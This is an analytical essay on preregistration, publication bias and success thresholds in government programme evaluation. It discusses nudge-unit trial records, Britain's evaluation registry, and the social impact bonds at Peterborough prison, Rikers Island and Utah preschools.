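Suppose the job-training evaluators notice that the course seems to have helped people over 50, a group they had not planned to examine, and report this only because it passes the 5% test. To pass, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its usual 95% interval always excludes zero. If training does nothing for this group, 95% of all such intervals should contain zero, but every interval that reaches the reader excludes it and is therefore wrong.

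The solution is to compare the estimate only with others that would also have been reported. If *z* is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and *Z* is what chance alone would produce, the corrected p-value in this simple case is

$$p = \frac{P(|Z| > |z|)}{P(|Z| > 1.96)} = \frac{P(|Z| > |z|)}{0.05}.$$

An estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero has an ordinary p-value of 0.036 but a corrected value of 0.71. At 3 standard errors the corrected value is 0.054, and at 4 it is 0.001. The correction leaves almost no evidence for a finding that only just qualified for reporting, but it hardly changes a very strong one.

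The same method handles more complicated reasons for deviating from a plan. The researcher lists every condition that led to the extra analysis, and the calculation accounts for all of them. Sarfati and Vilfort call these conditions the deviation set. Their main example is an experiment on sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The researchers had planned to analyse two ways of improving night-time sleep separately, but combined them after seeing that neither had much effect. The correction ranges from nothing to an economically important change, depending on how one describes the reasons for combining them.

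A change to the plan needs no correction if the reason for it had nothing to do with the data, such as an oversight or a new statistical method. By that standard, the twelfth GoBifo hypothesis needs no correction if the researchers are right that they forgot to list it.

The method depends on researchers giving their real reasons, and someone who has looked at thirty subgroups may not remember why one of them seemed worth reporting. It also assumes that they report every planned result, but more than a third of the papers in Ofosu and Posner's sample left some out. For a government evaluation, I would use it to supplement the verdict reached under the plan, never to replace it.

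### Programmes without a lottery

Many government programmes start everywhere at once, or go first to the people who need them most. Evaluators then have to find a comparison group afterwards, as NIESR did when it matched troubled families with similar ones outside the programme. Researchers rarely register these quasi-experimental studies. Only 4% of the plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample used observational data.

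Dee (2025), in *The Case for Preregistering Quasi-Experimental Program and Policy Evaluations*, argues that preregistration matters more when there is no lottery, because evaluators then have many more choices to make and so more room to find a flattering answer. He cites a study of nearly 22,000 statistical tests in leading economics journals, which found suspiciously few results just short of significance and too many just past it for two of the most common quasi-experimental methods. He also cites the experiment in which 73 teams studied immigration and the welfare state.

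The usual objection to pre-registering a study of existing data is that nobody can prove the researchers had not already looked at the data. In a randomised trial, the outcome data do not exist when researchers file the plan, but an evaluator using old employment records could run fifty analyses in private, choose one, and then register it.

Dee reports that the economist Fiona Burlig would limit registration to three situations in which outsiders can check:

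- The event has not happened yet.
- Nobody has collected the data yet.
- The data are available only through a formal procedure that records who had access and when.

The economist David Neumark provided a good early example of the second in the late 1990s, when he specified, before the data were available, how he would analyse the 1996 and 1997 changes to American minimum wage laws. The GoBifo researchers believe this was the first pre-analysis plan in economics. As an example of the third, the US Census Bureau often requires researchers to submit a detailed proposal before it releases confidential data, which leaves a dated record of their plans.

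Dee thinks these limits are too strict. In his view, most unreliable findings come from honest researchers who talk themselves into convenient choices, and a plan helps them even if nobody can verify it. Someone determined to cheat could also backdate a randomised trial. He suggests several safeguards for data that already exist:

- Researchers register before opening any files, then file dated amendments as they learn what the data contain.
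- One part of the team cleans the data without seeing who was in the programme, and another part estimates the effect.
- The team writes and tests its analysis on simulated data before it touches the real records.

If the team writes the plan before anyone has seen the data, it will be vague or need many amendments. Writing it after cleaning the data allows more precision but gives the team more chances to notice what the results will be.

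Dee's argument is convincing when applied to academics, but weaker for a ministry. Officials who want a programme to survive have a stronger motive than a professor to look at the data first, and they often hold the records. Their promise not to look is less credible, so Burlig's conditions are a better standard for government. A government can also meet them more easily, because it knows about its own programmes before they begin. If the evaluators of the Troubled Families programme had filed their matching method when the department published its payment rules, they would have done so before any results existed. They would have needed to amend the method later, when the councils' data turned out to be poor, but each amendment would have been dated.

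## Government evaluation units that commit to publishing

Officials who hold a programme's records can look at them before they register a plan, so some governments give the testing to a specialist unit with its own rules. The best known are nudge units, which run trials of small changes to letters, forms and default options. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or much altering the financial incentives. The ministry in the job-training example might ask such a unit to test whether a shorter invitation letter gets more people to attend the course.

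The British government set up the oldest of these units, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), in 2010. BIT is now a company outside government. In 2015 it opened a North American office, which mainly served city governments, and the Obama administration launched the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) to do similar work with federal agencies. Both American units kept a record of every trial they ran, whatever the result.

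### The full record against the published one

Those records allowed DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, to compare the units' randomised trials with nudge trials published in academic journals. According to the 2020 working-paper version, the units handed over all 165 trials they had run up to July 2019, 87% of which had never appeared in an academic paper. The researchers kept the 126 that had a clear control group, no financial incentives and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccination.

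| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical trial could reliably detect (points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Average effect on take-up (points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |

Small samples and selective publication can together produce a gap like this. Suppose a letter truly raises take-up from 26% to 27.4%, and a researcher tests it with 484 people in the treatment group and 484 in the control group. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so an estimate must reach about 5.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. If journals print only significant results, every published favourable estimate of the letter's effect will be at least four times too large. With 10,000 people in each group, an estimate of a little over one point would be significant, and publishing only significant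 results would distort the average much less.

The journal trials look as if they went through such a filter. More than four times as many of them fell just above the threshold for statistical significance as just below it, while the units' records showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five of the seven percentage points, to selective publication made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, which academics more often delivered in person and the units mostly sent by letter or email. The 70% estimate depends on the model, since the paper's 2020 version found that publication bias could account for the whole gap.

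Journal articles alone would also have made the units look more effective than they were, because researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 trials as academic papers, and significant results were over-represented among those. The average effect of 1.4 points is small, but a reworded letter costs almost nothing extra to send, so a government could reasonably set a much lower success threshold for a letter than for a training course.

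Even these records had gaps. DellaVigna and Linos explain in the supplement to their paper that the reports on three nudges gave the result only as not significant, with no figure. The researchers could read the estimate off a chart for two of the nudges, but they could not trace the third estimate and entered it as zero.

### Selective reporting inside a complete record

A unit that keeps every trial can still choose which outcomes to stress within each one. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, looked for signs of this in the same 126 trials. They fitted some statistical models to the estimates that assumed the units had reported everything, and others that assumed unwelcome estimates were less likely to appear. They then scored each model on fit, with a penalty for complexity, and converted the scores into weights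 that add up to one.

When the models combined up to two bell curves, as DellaVigna and Linos's had, the ones with selective reporting received about 96% of the weight. When Maier and colleagues allowed a third curve, their share fell to 75%. Under the best-fitting model, negative estimates were underreported, which would mean that the missing results came from nudges that backfired, not from ones that fell just short of significance.

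Maier and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems about right. The method infers that results are missing when there are fewer negative estimates than expected from a smooth curve. But negative estimates could be scarce simply because a clearer letter seldom discourages people.

They also checked OES's plans directly, because the office publishes them. Starting from the 50 most recent plans in August 2022, they found 32 that they could compare with a finished report:

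| What they found | Number |
|---|---|
| Report gave the planned main outcome or disclosed the change | 30 of 32 |
| Plan gave no sample size | 28 of 32 |
| Plan left out which background factors to adjust for | 6 of 32 |
| Report omitted the results of planned robustness checks | 14 of 22 |
| Report omitted planned secondary analyses | 13 of 29 |

OES did well on the most important item, the main outcome. The missing sample sizes are less worrying because the office mostly analyses records that agencies already keep, so it has less scope to keep recruiting people until a result becomes significant. But many plans did not state which agency would supply the records or which months they would cover, and an analyst who can choose the months afterwards has much the same freedom to search for a significant result. The omitted checks are harder to excuse. One plan left open how demographic factors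 would be handled and promised a second analysis without them as a safeguard, but the report omitted that analysis.

Maier and colleagues stress that none of this proves anyone at OES cherry-picked results. They could say much less about BIT because they couldn't obtain its plans in either Britain or the United States. BIT evidently kept good files, since it had let two economists go through its complete American record, but the public can't compare a BIT report with its plan. Maier and colleagues suggest that governments require disclosure in their contracts with BIT, and that units pay a small reward to anyone who finds a mismatch between a plan and a report.

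### The Office of Evaluation Sciences since 2025

OES's rules are stricter than those of most universities. Under the *OES Evaluation Policy*, staff post an analysis plan on the office's website before they work with any data. After the first analysis, a second analyst who has not seen the results repeats it, and the two settle any differences before the office finalises the findings. The office promises to publish all results, including null ones, and keeps control over their release.

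C2C's *Open Science Principles in Practice* (2025), a board paper from California's education data system, presents OES as a model and describes one of its trials. In August 2023, OES and the federal mental health agency tested a new recorded greeting for callers to the 988 suicide and crisis line, many of whom hung up before anyone answered. Over four weeks, about 197,000 calls heard the new greeting and a similar number heard the old one. The new greeting led to roughly 1,400 more calls reaching a counsellor, which OES scales up to 36,000 over a year of 5.9 million calls. OES also reported that callers were not significantly more likely to get through within 24 hours of their first attempt, so some of the extra connections may have been people who would have called back and got through anyway.

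The office, now formally called the Evaluation Sciences Division, has survived the cuts to the federal government that began in 2025. It belongs to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025), based on interviews with 13 staff that spring, found that leaders still supported evaluation, but that reorganisation and staff cuts had made it a lower priority than the work the law requires of each office. OES had completed 21 evaluations of GSA's own programmes between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but only four measured outcomes or impact.

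GSA's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) describes no randomised trial. Its three topics are filling empty desks, reducing disputes with losing bidders, and staff use of AI chat tools, and one part would estimate the tools' effect on productivity. The plan covers only GSA's own programmes, but OES still offers impact evaluations to other agencies. In June 2026, OES was using *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* to recruit evaluators on loan from universities and other employers. Evaluators who will return to academic jobs have their own reason to want the results published.

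The rule on plans also doesn't seem to cover every project. On the web page for one 2026 project with GSA, the Office of Evaluation Sciences says that the work is complete, that results are coming soon, and that it did not pre-register an analysis plan. The project was formative, meaning it aimed to improve something still in development, and a plan with a primary outcome makes less sense for that kind of work. But if more of the office's work is formative, its commitment to posting plans will cover less of what it does.

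GSA's interviews brought up a different problem, which I think is more serious. One interviewee said that some programme staff were reluctant to work with OES because they feared outsiders would judge them. If a unit tests only the programmes that agencies offer it, its results will cover a selected group even if it publishes all of them. Campbell's trapped administrators can decline an evaluation instead of suppressing its results.

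Other federal evaluators have fared much worse. In *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted* (2026), LS, who led the research office for anti-poverty programmes at the health department, describes withdrawn permission to post reports, manipulated findings and projects cancelled for political reasons. This is one insider's account, and it does not concern OES. But it shows how evaluators' promise to publish can fail when their superiors have not made the same promise.

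The numbers are consistent with a general decline. In *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, Hart (2026) counted federal staff in 97 occupations relevant to producing and using evidence. Their number fell by 16.6% between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1% for all federal staff. The federal data do not identify programme evaluators separately, so they don't show how many evaluators left.

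### Concluding before the results are known

Outside researchers worried about pressure from clients well before these cuts. *Nudging transparent behavioural science and policy* (Maynard and Munafò, 2018), by two University of Bristol psychologists, described the risks BIT ran by working so closely with governments. Academics who want a publishable finding are prone to changing the question to get one, which psychologists call HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Maynard and Munafò thought policymakers were prone to the reverse, which they named CoRKing, or concluding before the results are known. A minister who has already announced the answer wants a finding that fits it.

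The Treasury decided to extend the Troubled Families programme months before the first findings were due. An analysis plan only partly protects against such early decisions. It stops the evaluators from changing the method to suit the announcement, but the minister can still ignore the result. A published success threshold would help more, because the minister would then have to explain why a programme that missed its target was expanding.

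BIT's public record in October 2017 shows why Maynard and Munafò were concerned. The team had run more than 300 randomised trials in six years, and its website listed 30 academic and 39 policy publications. Eleven of these had appeared in journals, and one of the 11 had a study protocol on the site. Trials went unpublished partly because governments act on findings as soon as they arrive, and by then the officials who commissioned the trial have moved on to another problem and won't pay anyone to write it up.

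Their remedy was a nudge for the clients. BIT would award each project a badge on its website:

- Bronze, if the partner let BIT register the protocol before the trial.
- Silver, if BIT could also publish the data.
- Gold, if BIT could also publish a summary of the results.

Partners who feared revealing a trial too early could register the protocol privately and release it afterwards with its original date. The scheme focuses on the organisation that commissions the research, where the obstacle usually lies.

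The order of the badges seems wrong for government, though. A department could earn bronze without committing to publish any results, and many departments would find a two-page summary much easier to release than data on individuals. The lowest badge should require publishing the results. A badge is also a weak incentive for a minister to publish an embarrassing result, because the headlines would do the minister far more harm than a missing badge. Badges probably work best on departments that have no strong objection to publishing but never get round to it.

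### Britain's register of evaluations

All central government departments in Britain must list their planned, current and completed evaluations on the Evaluation Registry, a public website run by the Evaluation Task Force, a unit in the Cabinet Office. They must register a planned evaluation within 12 weeks of approving it internally, and always before data collection begins. By May 2026 the registry held more than 1,400 completed evaluations and more than 400 planned or ongoing ones.

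A register entry needs only a title, the type of evaluation, a general description of the programme and an indication of when the department expects to publish. It does not commit the department to an outcome measure, a forecast or a success threshold. An entry for Troubled Families would still have given MPs a date to hold the government to when they asked for evidence on the programme in 2014.

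The rules on plans are less strict. They appear in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research (TIGER)*, guidance written by Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink and issued by the government in May 2026. A department should finish its plans, time-stamp them and store them internally before collecting or analysing data. A quantitative evaluation also needs a statistical analysis plan that includes a calculation of whether the sample is large enough and gives enough detail for a third party to run the analysis without help. This level of detail is close to that required by Olken's two-programmer test.

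Departments should publish a plan only where this is "proportionate", which depends on the cost of the evaluation, the profile of the policy, the novelty of the method and the chance that others will reuse the work. This is sensible, since a small test of a reminder email doesn't need a public protocol. But the department itself judges what is proportionate, and the expensive, high-profile policies that benefit most from a public plan are also those for which a minister has most to lose.

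#### What-if rules

Evaluators often object that any analysis plan will have to change once they see the real data. Blumenau and colleagues suggest writing "what if" statements into the plan, which describe the analyses that the evaluators might run and the rule for choosing between them. In their example, a trial with a high drop-out rate may need a different method from one with a low rate.

For the job-training pilot, the ministry might want to survey people after a year to ask whether they are in work. Its plan could state that the evaluators will compare the survey answers if at least 80% of each group reply, and otherwise will use payroll tax records for everyone, even though these miss the self-employed. The evaluators can apply this rule by counting replies, before they know who found work.

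The trigger for switching data sources must not reveal whether the programme succeeded. A plan that switched from a survey to tax records "if the survey gives implausible results" would give an ineffective course two chances to appear effective. The trigger also needs a numerical threshold, because "if the response is poor" leaves the choice to someone who may have seen the estimates by then.

If something unforeseen makes evaluators depart from the plan, they should record the change and also report the analysis closest to the original, even if it is no longer the headline result. This lets readers see at once how much the change mattered, which they often could not tell in the audit of OES.

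Blumenau and colleagues also recommend testing whether other reasonable analysis choices would change the result. The Evaluation Task Force did this for a randomised trial of the Evaluation Academy, its own training course for civil servants. It identified six choices, such as whether to remove extreme values, and ran all 64 combinations. In every one, the course enlarged participants' networks in government, though by different amounts. This consistency is reassuring after the experiment with 71 research teams, and it supports the point that a lottery leaves analysts much less to disagree about. However, the unit was evaluating its own course, and the outcome seems easy to improve by bringing civil servants together.

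#### Plans that the public cannot see

Blumenau and colleagues give three reasons why public preregistration may be disproportionate in government. Programmes and timetables change, so a fixed public plan goes out of date. Publication takes staff time that a small evaluation may not justify. And a plan may contain commercial, security or personal information.

The possibility that plans will change is the weakest reason not to publish them, and the units' own guidance contains a counterexample. The Health-Led Trials tested an employment service for people with mild to moderate health conditions, so they are similar to the job-training pilot. The evaluators published their protocol before the service began, changed the design several times, and described each change in a dated amendment. Publishing also takes little extra work once someone has written the plan, which the rules already require.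 Sensitivity is a better reason to withhold a plan, but it usually justifies only a delay, like the one that PCI Registered Reports allows.

A department that does not want to publish a plan can email a time-stamped copy to the Evaluation Task Force, which then holds independent proof of what the department intended and when. The Australian Treasury similarly advises its evaluators to email the plan to a third party if they do not use a public registry. It also describes public preregistration as a commitment to publish whatever the result, which goes further than the British registry's rules on plans.

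Depositing a plan confidentially prevents a department from quietly rewriting it, if somebody later compares the deposited copy with the report. The public can't make that comparison without seeing the plan. The simplest improvement would be to release the plan on the day the report comes out, when most reasons for secrecy have gone.

#### The Office for Value for Money

The Treasury did publish its criteria for evaluating the Office for Value for Money, a new team in the department meant to reduce waste. The evaluators' plan was deliberately light. It listed questions about how the office worked, what it achieved and whether it was worth the money, with measures of success for each. The evaluators would answer these questions using documents, anonymous surveys and interviews with selected people who had dealt with the office. Blumenau and colleagues praise the plan for fixing the criteria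 for success in advance while leaving the evaluators free to adjust their methods.

The Treasury has set a welcome precedent by setting measures of success for part of itself. But the plan includes no comparison group, and it is hard to see what one would be, since there is only one Treasury. Interviews can show whether officials thought the office had changed their decisions, but not how much waste departments would have cut without it. The Troubled Families figures had the same flaw, so a positive result for the office would deserve less weight than one from the Health-Led Trials.

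### A funder's version

Unlike a department, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is an independent charity that pays for trials of programmes in schools. It publishes templates for trial protocols, non-randomised study protocols and statistical analysis plans. According to Blumenau and colleagues, it also archives the data from every impact evaluation it commissions. The archive holds data from almost 140 evaluations since 2011, in a secure service at the Office for National Statistics. To use it, researchers need accreditation and approval from the EEF and others, including the Department for Education.

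The archive is a stronger safeguard than a plan alone because, if an evaluator reported only the flattering outcomes, another researcher could apply for the data and calculate the rest. The need for approval weakens this safeguard a little, since it gives the EEF a say in who checks its trials, but OES and BIT share virtually no data.

The EEF's published results also suggest that it does not withhold disappointing findings. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis analysed large school trials, most of them the EEF's, and found a tiny average effect. A funder that published only its successes would have a much more impressive record. The EEF is the nearest thing in public policy to Campbell's experimental administrator. Its job is to find out which programmes work, and a programme's failure is attributed to whoever designed it, so the EEF can publish failures more easily than a minister can.

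### When a department breaks its promise

OES comes closer to a journal's in-principle acceptance than any British department does. Its plans are public before the analysis starts, and the promise to publish comes from people who don't run the programme. But its own staff approve each plan, with no outside reviewers, and it depends on its partners for data. Some of the OES projects that Maier and colleagues left out of their audit had no results, sometimes because the office could not obtain the records. An agency that has lost its enthusiasm for a trial can therefore keep the results from being published by not sending the records.

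The British registry is closer to ordinary preregistration, but it falls short of that for many evaluations because the public may see only a brief entry and no plan. The department that runs a programme usually also commissions and publishes its evaluation, and the guidance sets no penalty if the report never appears. The entry stays on the website, but an MP, an auditor or a journalist has to notice that the publication date has passed. A public entry is more than anyone had in 2014, but the Troubled Families delay led to nothing worse than an uncomfortable hearing and a critical report.

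The Evaluation Task Force could make it more visible when departments fail to publish, without any new powers over them. Every quarter, it could publish a list of overdue evaluations, with each department's name and the reason it gave for the delay. It could also accept deposited plans only on the condition that it may release them if the report is a year late. Voters would then learn what the department had set out to measure, so it would have less reason to withhold the report. The National Audit Office might be a safer place for the plans because it answers to Parliament, while the Task Force is part of the government.

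A promise in a policy document lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it. LS makes the same point about laws in an account of the American cuts. Agencies often continued research that the law said they "shall" do and dropped research that it said they "may" do. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to publish evaluation plans (Data Foundation, *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans*), but LS thinks that many of its requirements lacked funding or became symbolic. Officials also got around laws that called for "rigorous" or "independent" research without defining either word. A law on publication would need to specify which report the department must release, by what date, and who may release it if the department does not.

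## Social impact bonds in Peterborough, New York and Utah

A contract can tie payment to a published success threshold that a minister could otherwise ignore. In a social impact bond, private investors pay for a public service in advance. The government repays them, with a return, only if an independent assessor finds that the service achieved a result agreed beforehand. Otherwise the investors lose their money. The name is misleading because an ordinary bond promises repayment.

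An intermediary raises the money, hires the organisations that run the service and manages the contracts. Those organisations receive their fees whatever the results, so a small charity can take part without risking its own funds. Investors in a bond depend on someone else's measurement, whereas councils in the Troubled Families programme assessed their own claims for payment.

### Peterborough prison

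The first social impact bond began in September 2010 at Peterborough prison in England, for men serving sentences of less than a year. The probation service did not then supervise such prisoners after release. The non-profit Social Finance raised £5 million from 17 foundations and trusts (CNN, 2017). The money paid for the One Service, in which caseworkers and volunteers met men before their release and offered them help for up to a year afterwards.

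The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund agreed to pay if the men had fewer reconviction events than a comparison group. A reconviction event is an occasion on which a court convicts someone of one or more new offences, in this case offences committed within a year of release. The assessors had to count every eligible man who left the prison, including those who refused help. Disley, Rubin and colleagues (2011), in *Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation of the Social Impact Bond*, explain that this removed any reason to work only with the easiest cases. Counting reconviction events, rather than whether each man reoffended at all, gave the service a reason to help prolific offenders too.

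The investors would receive an early payment if reconviction events fell by 10% in any group of about 1,000 men. If no group reached 10%, they would still be paid if events fell by 7.5% across all the groups combined. The ministry and Social Finance chose these thresholds by calculating how large a fall had to be before they could distinguish it from chance. Meeting a threshold chosen this way shows that the service probably reduced reconvictions, but not that the reduction was worth the price, which the two sides negotiated separately as a fixed sum for each reconviction event avoided.

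The assessors matched each Peterborough man with ten men from other prisons who had similar backgrounds and criminal records. They had developed the method on men released in 2008, before the service existed. *Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Jolliffe and Hedderman, 2014) reports that the assessors matched the first group without seeing who had been reconvicted, so they could not adjust the comparison to suit either side.

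The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* gives the results:

| Men released | Fall in reconviction events | Threshold | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8.4% | 10% | No |
| Second group | 9.74% | 10% | No |
| Both groups | 9.0% | 7.5% | Yes |

The investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year.

### How solid was the 9%?

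The assessors' 2008 trial run gives one reason to doubt the first group's result. After matching, the Peterborough men averaged 1.64 reconviction events, against 1.71 for men from other prisons, a gap of about 4% two years before the programme began. Jolliffe and Hedderman note that the gap could be due to chance. If it was not, something about Peterborough that the records did not capture may explain about half of the first group's result.

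The choice of measure mattered too. In the Ministry of Justice's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond, HMP Doncaster, Payment by Results pilots* (2014), government statisticians applied the ministry's usual measures to the first group. The share of men who reoffended was 4.0% lower than in the comparison group and the number of offences per man was 2.1% lower, both reductions well short of 7.5%.

A new team of assessors later tried to reproduce the first group's 8.4% and got 2.6%. They did not have the first team's computer code, according to Dorsett (2017), *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*. Averaging 2.6% with the second group's 9.74% gives about 6%, and at that figure the investors would have received nothing. The ministry had agreed to use the published 8.4%, so the payment stood. The difference between the two estimates for the first group was not statistically significant, but payment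 depended on a fixed threshold.

The new team also changed the rule for assigning men to the Peterborough or comparison group. Under the old rule, a man who left another prison and then served a short sentence at Peterborough counted as a Peterborough man, and such men tend to have more reconvictions. Under the new rule, only a man's first release in the period counted. Dorsett tested both rules on the second cohort, using a slightly different set of prisons. Reconvictions fell by 6.7% under the old rule and 12.7% under the new one. The team had recommended the change after studying only the first cohort, so it could not have chosen the rule for its effect on the second.

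Dorsett's figures imply a standard error of about 5 percentage points for each group, or about 3.6 for the two together, so the 95% confidence interval around the 9.0% runs from roughly 2% to 16%. This result would be inconclusive under the strict rule in the job-training example. The contract used the estimate alone, because an investor either gets paid or does not. It still protected the government reasonably well, since a useless service would have had only about a 2% chance of reaching 7.5% across both groups. The investors carried more of the risk from chance, because a service that truly cut reconvictions by 7.5% would have missed that target half the time.

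### A reform removes the comparison group

The bond was supposed to run until 2017 and cover a third group of men. But the government's national probation reform, Transforming Rehabilitation, introduced compulsory supervision for all prisoners serving short sentences. Men leaving other prisons would now get help too, so they could no longer serve as a comparison group. Disley and colleagues had warned in 2011 that a national roll-out would make this kind of comparison impossible.

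From July 2014 the ministry paid the One Service an ordinary fee for its work with the third group. The first official result came out that August. The reform also tied probation companies' pay to reoffending, so the ministry extended payment by results across the country before it knew whether its own pilot had worked. The pilot's contract did not require the government to wait for the results.

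The final results appeared in July 2017. Webster (2017), who writes a blog on drugs and crime, noted that they were about a year late and came without a press release, even though they were favourable.

### Rikers Island

The first American social impact bond paid for group therapy for 16- to 18-year-olds at Rikers Island, New York City's largest jail. In 2012 the investment bank Goldman Sachs agreed to lend up to $9.6 million to MDRC, a research organisation that managed the project. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the city's mayor at the time, Michael Bloomberg, guaranteed up to $7.2 million of the loan.

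The city's payment depended on how far the programme reduced the teenagers' return to jail. Olson and Phillips, in *Rikers Island*, an account by two Goldman employees, set out the schedule, which included these steps:

| Reduction | City's payment | City's expected long-term net savings |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | $4.8 million | at least $1 million |
| 10% | $9.6 million | at least $1 million |
| 11% | $10.1 million | $1.7 million |
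| 16% | $10.9 million | $11.7 million |
| 20% | $11.7 million | $20.5 million |

The city expected to save money at every threshold, so the thresholds reflected what a result was worth. However, payments rose sharply between the lowest thresholds, so a reduction of 10.0% would have earned twice as much as one of 9.9%.

The Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit research group, evaluated the program. It first assigned teenagers at random to housing units with or without therapy, but abandoned this design after the jail moved about 40% of them to other units for reasons of security or space. *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program* (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016) instead compares 1,470 teenagers who entered the jail in 2013 with teenagers who entered between 2006 and 2010, matched on 34 characteristics. It counts the days each teenager spent back in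 jail, after a new arrest, in the year following release.

Policing and crime in the city had changed between the two periods, so the evaluators needed to know how much jail time would have changed anyway. They used 19-year-olds, who were too old for the programme. The calculation went as follows:

1. The earlier teenagers spent an average of 32.8 days back in jail, and those who entered in 2013 spent 37.2 days, an increase of 13.4%.
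2. Over the same period, the average for 19-year-olds rose from 26.8 to 28.9 days, or 8.0%.
3. Without the programme, the teenagers' average would therefore have risen by 8.0% as well, from 32.8 to 35.4 days.
4. The actual figure of 37.2 days was 5.1% higher than that.

The 5.1% increase was not statistically significant, and the contract required a reduction. Parsons and colleagues treat the result as no effect, which goes a little too far because they did not publish a confidence interval. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the data rule out a modest benefit.

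The evaluators did change one rule, raising the minimum jail stay for inclusion in the study from five days to seven in early 2014, after finding that teenagers with shorter stays rarely got any therapy. The change probably favoured the programme, since it removed people the therapy could not have helped, but it made no difference to the outcome.

### Who lost money, and what happened next

Goldman had lent $7.2 million by the time the results arrived. Bloomberg Philanthropies covered $6 million of this, Goldman lost $1.2 million and the city paid nothing. According to The Bond Buyer's *No Success Like Failure*, the contract included a checkpoint after three years. The city used it to stop the programme on 31 August 2015, which also ended the plan to measure the teenagers' return to jail a second time, after two years.

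*What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond* (Anderson and Phillips, 2015), written by executives from the two funders, calls the bond a success because taxpayers did not pay for a program that failed. The quick decision to end the program supports this view, especially compared with the early extension of Troubled Families. But the paper also says private capital carried all the risk, when a charity absorbed five-sixths of the loss. That charity could have given the city a grant for the therapy and the evaluation without a bank.

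The failure is less surprising than it seemed in 2015. Goldman's staff had relied on a review of 58 studies that supported this general type of therapy, but an earlier randomised trial of the specific method used at Rikers had found no effect on young offenders. Lockdowns at the jail also often interrupted sessions, MDRC's David Butler said in WNYC's *Social Impact Bond Shows No Impact* (2015). Only 11% of those who attended finished all twelve steps of the course.

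### Preschool in Utah

In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million to expand preschool for low-income children around Salt Lake City. The charity United Way of Salt Lake managed the project. The backers expected that children who were better prepared when they started school would need less special education, which would save the state money.

The contract measured those savings in three steps, which the funders describe in United Way of Salt Lake's *The Utah High Quality Preschool Program*:

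1. Children starting preschool took a picture vocabulary test. Those with very low scores, two standard deviations or more below the average, counted as likely to need special education later.
2. Evaluators followed these children through school until the end of sixth grade, at about age 12.
3. For every year that one of them did not use special education, the investors received $2,470, or 95% of what the state would have spent. This would continue until they had recovered their loans plus 5% interest, after which their share would fall to 40%.

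In the first year, 595 children attended and the test flagged 110 four-year-olds, only one of whom used special education in kindergarten. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Pay for Success Is Working in Utah* puts the savings at $281,550, of which the investors' 95% share is about $267,000.

This formula has no comparison group and assumes that all 110 children would have needed special education without preschool. In November 2015 early-education experts told *The New York Times* that this was implausible. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015), they said that even preschools with more funding cut the use of special education by half at most, and usually by 10% to 20%.

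The investors' payment depends heavily on the assumption. If preschool halves the use of special education, and one flagged child used it, about two would have used it without preschool. Preschool would then have kept one child out, earning the investors $2,470. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be several children, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 109. A three-year-old can also score badly on an English vocabulary test because the family speaks Spanish at home.

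United Way's president, Bill Crim, replied to the critics in *When Solid Data Leads to Action*. He says that experts in Utah and elsewhere had vetted the method, and that the newspaper had unfairly compared poor children with children of all incomes. His main evidence is an earlier study of 737 low-income children who had attended the same type of preschool. The test flagged 238 of them, and only 11 had used special education by the end of third grade.

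All the children in that study had been to preschool, however, so the study, like the contract, had no comparison group. Its results are equally consistent with a remarkably effective preschool and with a test that flags far too many children. The study also weakens the funders' case because the backers knew, before anyone signed the contract, that about 95% of flagged children had stayed out of special education. A repeat of that result would bring the investors almost the maximum payment, whether or not preschool had caused it.

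### Comparing the three contracts

| | Peterborough | Rikers Island | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Reconviction events | Days back in jail after a new arrest | Flagged children not using special education |
| Estimate of what would have happened anyway | Similar men from other prisons | Similar teenagers from earlier years, adjusted using 19-year-olds | Assumption that every flagged child would need special education |
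| Basis of the threshold | Smallest fall distinguishable from chance | Value of the savings to the city | No threshold, only a payment per child |
| Outcome for investors | Repaid with about 3% a year | Lost $1.2 million of $7.2 million | First payment of about $267,000 |

All three measures came from official records and related to public costs, so none was a bad choice in itself. The estimate of what would have happened without each programme mattered more. For example, the ministry behind the Peterborough bond ran a similar scheme at Doncaster prison. The contractor, Serco, would keep its full fee if the share of released men who were reconvicted fell at least 5 percentage points below the 2009 level of 58.0%. The first-year rate was 52.2%, so Serco met the target.

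The reoffending rate had already dropped to 53.4% among men released in the year before the scheme started. It fell by another 1.2 points the next year, compared with 0.9 points at similar prisons. Men entering the scheme were also slightly less likely to reoffend, judging by their age and criminal history. Because the scheme's results were compared with a single past year, Serco kept money for a decline that had mostly happened before the scheme began.

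### How money changes the argument over criteria

Investors gain from an easy test and the government gains from a strict one, so a contract can produce the adversarial review that a ministry would otherwise have to arrange. At Peterborough, the ministry and Social Finance disagreed about which men belonged in the first group. Settling the sample and collecting the data took 11 months, but both sides had a reason to check the list.

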